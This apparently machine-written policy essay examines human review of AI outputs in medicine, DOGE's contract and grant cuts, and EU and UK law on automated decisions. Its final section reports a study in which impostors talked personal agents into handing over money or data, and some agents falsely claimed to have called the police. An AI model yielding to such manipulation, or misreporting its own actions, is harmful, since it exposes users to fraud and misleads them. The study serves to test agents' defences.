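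Microsoft's diagnostic system had to request information step by step and revise its hypotheses as results came in, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Earlier tests often gave a model all the relevant facts at once, or a list of answers to choose from. On 304 very hard cases from The New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

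The emergency result is more relevant to everyday care because medical journals choose unusual or confusing cases. A generalist with such a patient would normally call a specialist, but the physicians in the study worked alone. Still, a 33-point lead on more ordinary cases is hard to attribute to the choice of cases.

Results from an older version of the test suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy by itself, at an estimated cost of $7,850 in tests and visits per case. The MAI-DxO panel reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. The panel therefore helped mainly by ordering tests more economically.

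All the cases were simulated, so the study can't show whether patients would do better. Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers an April study in Science by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Microsoft also plans a study with Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

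How much a physician would add by reviewing the system's answers depends on whether physicians tend to be right in the cases the system gets wrong, which neither score shows. If their successes on the emergency cases were unrelated to the system's, they would know the right answer in 47% of the cases it fails. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would then be right 89% of the time. But physicians might fail on the same cases as the system, and they don't know in advance which answer is better.

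### When a reviewer makes a good model worse

In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, Emanuel and three co-authors argue that physicians who supervise AI may soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence, chiefly a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results significantly worse. The essay attributes the worse results partly to a tendency to override algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and partly to people losing skills they no longer practise.

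Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay also concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations, but its basic argument rests on arithmetic.

The earlier rule for when review pays counted only the errors that a reviewer catches. A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let p again be the probability that the model is wrong and d the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Let f be the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review then changes accuracy by

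p·d − (1−p)·f.

It raises accuracy only if

d/f > (1−p)/p.

For review to improve accuracy, a reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one if the model is right 80% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if it is right 98% of the time.

The table compares two hypothetical reviewers over 1,000 cases. The sceptical reviewer corrects 50% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones, while the deferential reviewer does so for 10% and 1% respectively.

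| Model's accuracy | Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Sceptical | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 80% | Deferential | 20 | 8 | 81.2% |
| 90% | Sceptical | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 90% | Deferential | 10 | 9 | 90.1% |
| 98% | Sceptical | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |
| 98% | Deferential | 2 | 10 | 97.2% |

With the 98% model, the sceptical reviewer nearly triples the number of wrong answers, from 20 to 59. The deferential reviewer does less damage but leaves 18 of the model's 20 errors uncorrected, most likely including any serious ones. Telling doctors to trust the model more, or to trust it less, doesn't solve this, because both reviewers are ten times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Both therefore lower accuracy once the model's error rate falls below about 9%. To do better, a reviewer has to become more able to tell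 right answers from wrong ones, for example by having more time or a blood test that the model never saw.

The mammogram study gives an idea of how real reviewers might do. Its very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 45.5% of cases where the software's suggestion was wrong, and a wrong rating in 17.7% of cases where it was right. At those rates, their review would raise accuracy only if the software was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 50%. These thresholds are probably too high, because the ratings are partly a matter of judgment and some of the "wrong" ones may have been reasonable. The readers were also influenced by software that had just been right ten times in a row.

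### Rare but serious errors

Accuracy counts every error equally, which can make review look worse than it is. Missing a blood clot in the lungs can kill a patient, while ordering an unnecessary scan to rule one out usually costs money and some radiation. If L is the average loss from an error that the reviewer corrects, M the average loss from a right answer that the reviewer spoils, and c the cost of a review, then review pays when

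p·d·L > (1−p)·f·M + c.

With the 98% model, the sceptical reviewer corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils 49 right ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if the average corrected error would have done more than 4.9 times as much harm as the average spoiled answer does. That could easily be true of a reviewer who looks only for a few dangerous mistakes, such as a missed clot or a drug the patient is allergic to. It is much less likely for one who reconsiders every diagnosis from scratch.

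Hospitals can also reduce M. A reviewer who disagrees with the model could refer the case to a second physician instead of replacing the answer. A mistaken objection would then usually only delay the patient's care, and a correct one would still stop the error. Utah's trial used a second physician this way. Referral doesn't catch errors that the first reviewer never questions, so it works best with a reviewer who is willing to object.

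No one knows how often physicians would catch a serious error that occurs once in a thousand cases. The trials planted errors in half of the cases, and the mammogram study planted them in 30% of cases after the first ten. Doctors who have approved hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may well be less alert than the volunteers in a 75-minute experiment. A hospital could find out by occasionally adding a known error to the queue and removing it before it can affect a patient, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. To estimate f as well, the hospital would need to include recommendations that a specialist panel has confirmed, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

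## US agencies that cut contracts and grants on a model's answers

The physicians in those trials could read the whole case before accepting or rejecting the model's advice. In two US government reviews in early 2025, officials gave a model only an extract or short summary of each contract or grant. In one review, they appear to have adopted its answers without checking them. Nobody had manipulated the model in either review.

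President Trump signed an executive order on February 26, 2025, giving agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. They had to consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President that Elon Musk then ran.

### The first pages of each contract

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started working there for DOGE on March 17. He finished the first version of a tool for sorting the contracts the next day, ProPublica (2025) reported. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the department could supposedly do without them.

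The tool used older OpenAI models that the VA was already paying for. It gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. In a government contract, those pages are mostly summary information. The model first extracted details such as the vendor and the contract's value, then read the same text again and decided whether the contract was munchable.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the instructions given to the model, which ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Direct care, such as a bedside nurse, was Level 0, and consultants the VA needed and could not replace with its own staff were Level 1. The model was to spare both levels and flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", along with any service that VA employees could easily take over.

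These last two tests mattered most. Nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care, and in a third of cases the model wrote that VA staff could do the work. It had no information about how many staff the VA had or what they could do. Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the department from taking on more staff.

The instructions also contradicted each other. They put "healthcare technology management", the hospital term for looking after medical devices, on the list to cut, and the maintenance of critical medical equipment on the list to keep. Three further instructions corrected mistakes from earlier runs, and all three were to flag more contracts. Lavingia guessed that a DOGE colleague had found an earlier version not aggressive enough.

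The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes used an outdated version of the contract and sometimes took an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database, so the tool didn't need a model for this step. Even without the database, a count of repeated values would have exposed the problem.

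### One question about each grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the grantees' lawsuits, uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

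NEH staff had already rated the grants made under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and two other subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cut among those that staff had marked "not applicable". Both were in their twenties and had never worked with grants.

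Fox copied the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", give a reason and be under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither official read the grant applications, the staff's assessments of them or the projects' websites.

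ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that it would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and a museum of ornamental metalwork. Its answers described the recordings as sharing "valuable cultural heritage" and the museum as promoting "inclusivity in the field".

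ChatGPT classifying a grant as related to DEI was enough to end it. Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep. Grants that ChatGPT classified as unrelated could still be cancelled. About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, while McMahon counts 1,057 that officials terminated for their supposed connection to DEI. Most of the others would therefore have been cancelled regardless of ChatGPT's classification. With about 97% of the grants cancelled, its answers probably did more to supply reasons than to determine how many grants survived.

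The grantees never saw those reasons. The NEH told them by letter that their grants no longer served its priorities and that it was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The metalwork museum could not have known that a model had misjudged it, or that it should explain what it did.

### The court's ruling

The use of ChatGPT became known only through the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned an AI tool. The government produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a proper search.

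On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for viewpoints the government disliked. The judge also found that the terminations violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Collins (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the ruling permanently bars the terminations. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, said that the court had ordered the reinstatement of every grant. McMahon noted that grantees might have to sue in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, to get the money the government owes them under the grants.

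The ruling doesn't prohibit agencies from using a chatbot to sort grants. Officials who had read every application in full and applied the same test would have lost on the same constitutional grounds. McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary under administrative law, the claim for which the quality of the sorting would have mattered most.

### What a better model would fix

Four things went wrong in these reviews: the model made mistakes, it lacked information, the criterion was vague, and at the NEH an official's name went on decisions that nobody had properly examined. A better model would mainly fix the first problem. The clearest mistake was at the VA, where the model flagged many audits and compliance reviews as "soft services" even though its instructions explicitly exempted them. Current models follow long lists of exceptions more reliably, and they would be less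 likely to value a thousand contracts at $34 million each.

Even an excellent model can't use text it isn't given. At the VA, the model once wrote "not found" for every detail of a contract, treated the work as administrative and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica noted that OpenAI already had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text. With one of those, Lavingia could have included far more of each contract. At the NEH, Fox never tried to supply the applications, so the length of the text wasn't the obstacle. A better model might have replied that a short description wasn't enough to decide, but Fox had required a yes or a no.

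A vague criterion is harder to fix, because the question may have no right answer. ChatGPT classified a project to digitize African-American newspapers from California as related to DEI, on the grounds that it would preserve "underrepresented voices". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, disagreed. More facts about the newspapers wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement was about what counts as DEI. A better model could apply one definition consistently, but officials would still have to choose that definition and make sure it was lawful. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority communities, so even a model that identified such work perfectly would have selected the wrong grants to cut.

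McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what DOGE wanted and supplied reasons to please it. Models do tend to agree with their users, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. It asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about history or culture does. Asking a neutrally worded question about the same descriptions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

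A better model could even make the problem with approval worse. The reason given for the metalwork museum is so weak that anyone who reads it will want to check the answer. A better model would write more convincing reasons, including for its wrong answers, so a hurried official would have less cause to check them.

### Speed, volume and human approval

Lavingia's main defence was that nobody could review so many contracts by hand within 30 days. That justified using a model to decide which contracts people should read first, but not acting on its answers without reading the contracts. At half an hour each, 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours, or about 240 people working full time for four weeks. But once the tool had narrowed the list to about 2,000, 50 people could have reviewed them in a week, at an hour per contract.

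"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica, and he says nobody did. He put the contracts labelled "munchable" at the top of a list, gave it to VA employees and left the decisions to others. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it, and Lavingia said staff had corrected the wrong values.

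The numbers partly support this. By June 2025, the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, so at least 1,400 of those the tool had flagged were still in place, though some may have been waiting for a decision. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. That doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations or that reviewers hadn't read the contracts.

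There are also reasons to doubt how thorough the reviews were. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. ProPublica also reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than on the lists the VA had disclosed, and that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without a complete list of what the model flagged and what the reviewers decided, outsiders can't calculate how often anyone overruled the model.

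The defence fails at the NEH because the sorting spreadsheet had about 1,160 rows, and at two minutes each Fox could have read every description and answer in a week. Officials were in a hurry partly by choice. Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a tactic.

The final human approval was mostly a formality. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but he also wrote that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent out the termination letters, on which DOGE staff had already typed McDonald's signature. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

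Fox, the other person who might have examined the answers, called them only an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. An attentive reader would surely have questioned the Dutch house or the metalwork museum, even though automation bias makes attentive reviewers miss errors too, as the physicians' results showed.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people made the decisions. McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

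### The federal rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office issued its current rules for agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, on April 3, 2025, the same day that Fox reported sending most of the termination letters. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had similar safeguards.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, health and access to important government services. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision.

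Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects and whether the data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and make sure they can intervene. People harmed by a decision should, where appropriate, get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing if they would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work, and small, temporary pilots can be exempt.

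If agencies had applied these rules properly, they would have caught much of what went wrong. A test on 50 contracts with known values would probably have revealed the $34 million error. Officials carrying out an assessment would have had to consider whether a few lines of text were enough to judge a grant, and an appeal would have let the metalwork museum answer the charge. But the rules work only if an agency accepts that the model's output was a principal basis for its decision. Officials who regard the output as an intermediary step may conclude that the rules don't apply. There is a similar dispute in European law over when a score counts as a decision.

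Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Outsiders can't easily judge how well agencies have complied, because each agency classifies its own systems and grants its own waivers. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but these list only what officials report, so they could easily omit a case like one official pasting grant descriptions into ChatGPT.

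## European law on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has given people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling someone's benefits has a legal effect. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application may not, but can affect the person just as much. The GDPR protects people, not organizations, so a company that lost a contract in the Veterans Affairs review couldn't have relied on Article 22 even in Europe.

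The regulation, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, lets an organization leave a significant decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, must meet stricter conditions.

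Outside these exceptions, an organization breaks the law even if nobody complains, because the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a ban in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the ban by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. For human involvement to count under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

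A Dutch court applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. In three cases, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Placing the burden of proof on Uber helped the drivers, because they couldn't see how its reviewers worked.

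### When a credit score is the decision

Sometimes one company runs the software and another acts on the result. SCHUFA, a private company, rates how likely people in Germany are to pay their debts, and lenders use its scores. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. When the commissioner declined to act, OQ took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice what Article 22 meant.

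The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA clearly calculated its scores automatically, but it was less clear whether a score could be a decision when a bank still had to say yes or no. According to an analysis on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

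The Court's other argument was that if only the bank's answer counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have had to explain because it would not have counted as the decision-maker. This argument is the more persuasive of the two, and it applies equally well to a language model that one company runs for another.

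The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provided an exception. In 2025, the Court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer who had sought a phone contract for €10 a month. It added that a person can demand an explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

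Under this test, the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, so a scoring company may not know which rules apply to it unless it asks its customers how they use the scores. The Court also gave no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it.

### A ranking of job applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. A language model summarizes each one in three lines and ranks them all. A manager spends half an hour on the list, an average of 4.5 seconds per application, then invites the top 20 applicants to an interview and adds two from further down whose summaries look interesting. The manager has followed the model's ranking for all but two of the 380 people below the top 20, and rejected the other 378.

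For those 378 people, the ranking is very probably the decision. If a recruitment firm produced it, the case closely resembles SCHUFA's. If the employer ran the model itself, a court would ask whether the manager's part was meaningful, which in practice is much the same test. But the manager meets the 22 people who got an interview and gets information the model didn't have, so the final choice among them is probably a human one, even if the ranking still influences it.

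A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a manager relied on the model. If the model ranked the applicants sensibly, another manager might read all 400 applications before seeing the ranking and reject the same 378 people. To tell the two managers apart, a court would need to know what each read, in what order and for how long. An employer without such records could struggle, as Uber did, to prove that its review was real.

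If the ranking counts as the decision, the employer needs one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. Under the 2018 guidelines, software may be necessary to draw up a shortlist from tens of thousands of applications. But a person could read this employer's 400 applications in 20 hours, at three minutes each, so the employer would struggle to show that it had no alternative.

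### What a human overseer must be able to do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves. Article 14 requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
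- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 also names automation bias. The system's design must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, especially when it makes recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

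For the hiring manager, being able to disregard the ranking matters far more than having a stop button. But the manager can do this sensibly only by comparing the ranking with the applications. A tool that showed three-line summaries and hid the CVs would make that comparison nearly impossible, even if its manual had clear instructions for overriding a ranking.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating a model's output critically, but its errors still misled them. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions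 for police and border authorities.

The two laws can also work against each other. If the employer gives the manager the CVs, enough time and real authority, as the AI Act intends, the rejections are no longer solely automated, so the applicants lose their right under Article 22 to contest them. The AI Act partly makes up for this with a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions, but that right doesn't require the employer to reconsider them.

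### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). It also covers decisions on public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, and some work for police, border authorities and courts. The entry on courts includes arbitration, so it would probably cover the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator if that system were used in Europe. A system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor or preparatory work that doesn't materially influence a decision. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, such as those that rank applicants.

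An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot for hiring can take on the developer's duties under the Act, even though the chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it that way. A manager who pastes 400 CVs into a chatbot, much as a DOGE official did with grant descriptions, could therefore create more legal obligations for the company than one who buys a specialized tool.

The list is based on the kind of decision involved and takes little account of what a system can access. It would not normally include an office assistant that reads confidential mail or an agent that runs a shop, although outsiders have manipulated both kinds of system.

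Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products, the trade association Leaseurope reported. One reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is reasonable, since engineers need to know what "effectively overseen" requires before they can build for it. But the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

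Article 22, by contrast, is in force, though the EU may amend it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second omnibus that would change the contract exception. The law firm Philip Lee explains that an organization could then rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The employer with 400 applications would no longer be ruled out just because a person could read them in 20 hours. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concludes the change would also have strengthened Uber's position. Uber's token review would still not have counted as meaningful, but Uber might no longer have needed a meaningful review to justify its decisions.

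An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) brought it back, along with the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has a position too, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament to have one in February 2027. It may take longer, because Parliament's negotiations have since paused over a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

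### Britain's wider permission

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Most automated decisions no longer have to meet one of the three exceptions. An organization can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests if the person's interests don't outweigh them. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

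The organization must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can't avoid these duties by having a manager approve a list without reading it.

The government argued that the old rule was restrictive and hard to interpret, which discouraged organizations from automating decisions even where automation would have been useful. It expected clearer rules to help the economy and public services. A taskforce of Conservative MPs had gone further in 2021, recommending that Article 22 be abolished, but the government of the time decided to keep a right to human review.

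Under the British rules, the employer could let the model reject the 378 applicants without involving a manager. A manager who spent 4.5 seconds on each application wasn't protecting them much. It is arguably more honest for the employer to admit that a machine decided and offer a proper review to anyone who asks, though only people who object would get one. The British Act lets any organization that has a legal ground and provides the safeguards begin with no prior review, whereas Utah's waiver covers a single company, whose physicians had to start by checking every renewal.

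### Ben Green's objection

European and British law both depend on people being able to correct a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, disputes that they can. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. According to Green, the research shows that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't dependably help.

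Green also claims that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would never let an algorithm cut people's benefits by itself may adopt the same algorithm once an official has to sign each decision. If the algorithm makes mistakes, the agency and its vendor can blame the official, who may have had no realistic chance of noticing the mistakes. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities was in a similar position when DOGE ended the endowment's grants.

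The experiments with doctors support the claim that reviewers miss many errors, but very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. Defenders of oversight can therefore answer that organizations should improve the review by choosing capable reviewers and giving them time, evidence and the power to change the result.

Good review uses up the time the model was supposed to save. The hiring manager would need 19 hours to read the 380 low-ranked applications properly, compared with 20 hours to read all 400 without a model. A random sample of 40 of them would take only two hours. If the model had ranked a tenth of the 380 too low, the sample would contain about four of these 38 people. That should be enough to warn the employer of a problem, but the other 34 would still lose their chance unless the employer went back through the rest.

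A right to contest a decision gives a role to the person with a strong reason to look for mistakes. A rejected applicant may know that the model overlooked four years of experience, which a reviewer who sees only the summary can't know. But few people may use the right. If 10% of wrongly rejected applicants object and the employer corrects 60% of those cases, it corrects only 6% of wrongful rejections. People are also unlikely to contest mistakes in their own favour, such as a high ranking for a job they can't do.

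People also need information to contest a decision. Uber drivers used their right of access under the GDPR to find out how the company's systems affected their work. Turki reports that the Commission's second omnibus could let employers refuse such requests when a worker wants the data for another purpose, such as evidence in an employment dispute. The Council's draft from May appears to limit refusals to requests made with abusive intent, which would be much better for workers. Under either version, applicants who don't know that a model ranked them are unlikely to request this information.

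Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it for that decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. The AI Act requires less. Public bodies and some companies must describe their oversight arrangements before using certain high-risk systems, but they don't have to show that the arrangements work.

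An employer could run such a test on the hiring manager by placing 30 strong applications low in a trial ranking. If the manager picked out only five, the employer would know that the review was failing before any real applicant lost an interview. Even if the manager found all 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule, and a manager who expects a test may read more carefully. The employer should also have other managers read the same applications without any ranking. They will overlook some strong candidates too, and if they overlook just as many, the fault may not lie with the model or the oversight.

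## Arguments for and against limiting what models may decide

Ben Green would let an agency use an algorithm once the agency had shown that people could oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would rule out fully autonomous agents altogether. For *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they reviewed agent products and research and listed 14 values that agents can serve or damage, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They asked how handing more control to agents affects each value.

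### What "fully autonomous" means

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing except its own text | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs |
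| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints." Models make mistakes at every level of autonomy, but the consequences grow as the level rises. At the lowest level, a simple processor that gets a fact wrong produces a wrong sentence. A model with tools can choose the wrong tool because of the same mistake, and over many steps one error can cause others. At the first four levels, developers can contain the damage, for example by blocking contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block.

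Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, but find none that clearly requires the highest level of autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

The definition makes it hard to tell what they would ban. A coding agent that writes and runs new code is at the top of the table, but if it works in a sandbox, it stays within predefined constraints and doesn't meet the definition. Other researchers use different definitions. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve the term for systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The schemes that the survey covers also name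 their levels inconsistently, with "consultant" referring to the AI in one and the user in another.

The levels are also a poor guide to harm. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, ChatGPT was a simple processor, the lowest level, yet its one-word answers ended grants. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, avoids this problem by separating an agent's "action-space", which is what it can do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides how to do it. Most of the arguments below concern authority, which a model can have at any level.

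### Manipulation

An agent acts on messages from people it can't identify, and they can persuade it to change what it does. If it also controls money or private data, a dishonest stranger can get them by talking to it. So an agent that strangers can reach shouldn't control either.

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play impostors who wrote to personal agents in a simulated world of payment, shopping and messaging apps. A typical impostor asked first for $50 for parking and later for a $3,000 surgery deposit. In 160 Chinese-language tasks, the impostors got money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 35.0% and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. For the ten models also tested in English, the rate ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have checked, and some agents falsely said they had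 called the police.

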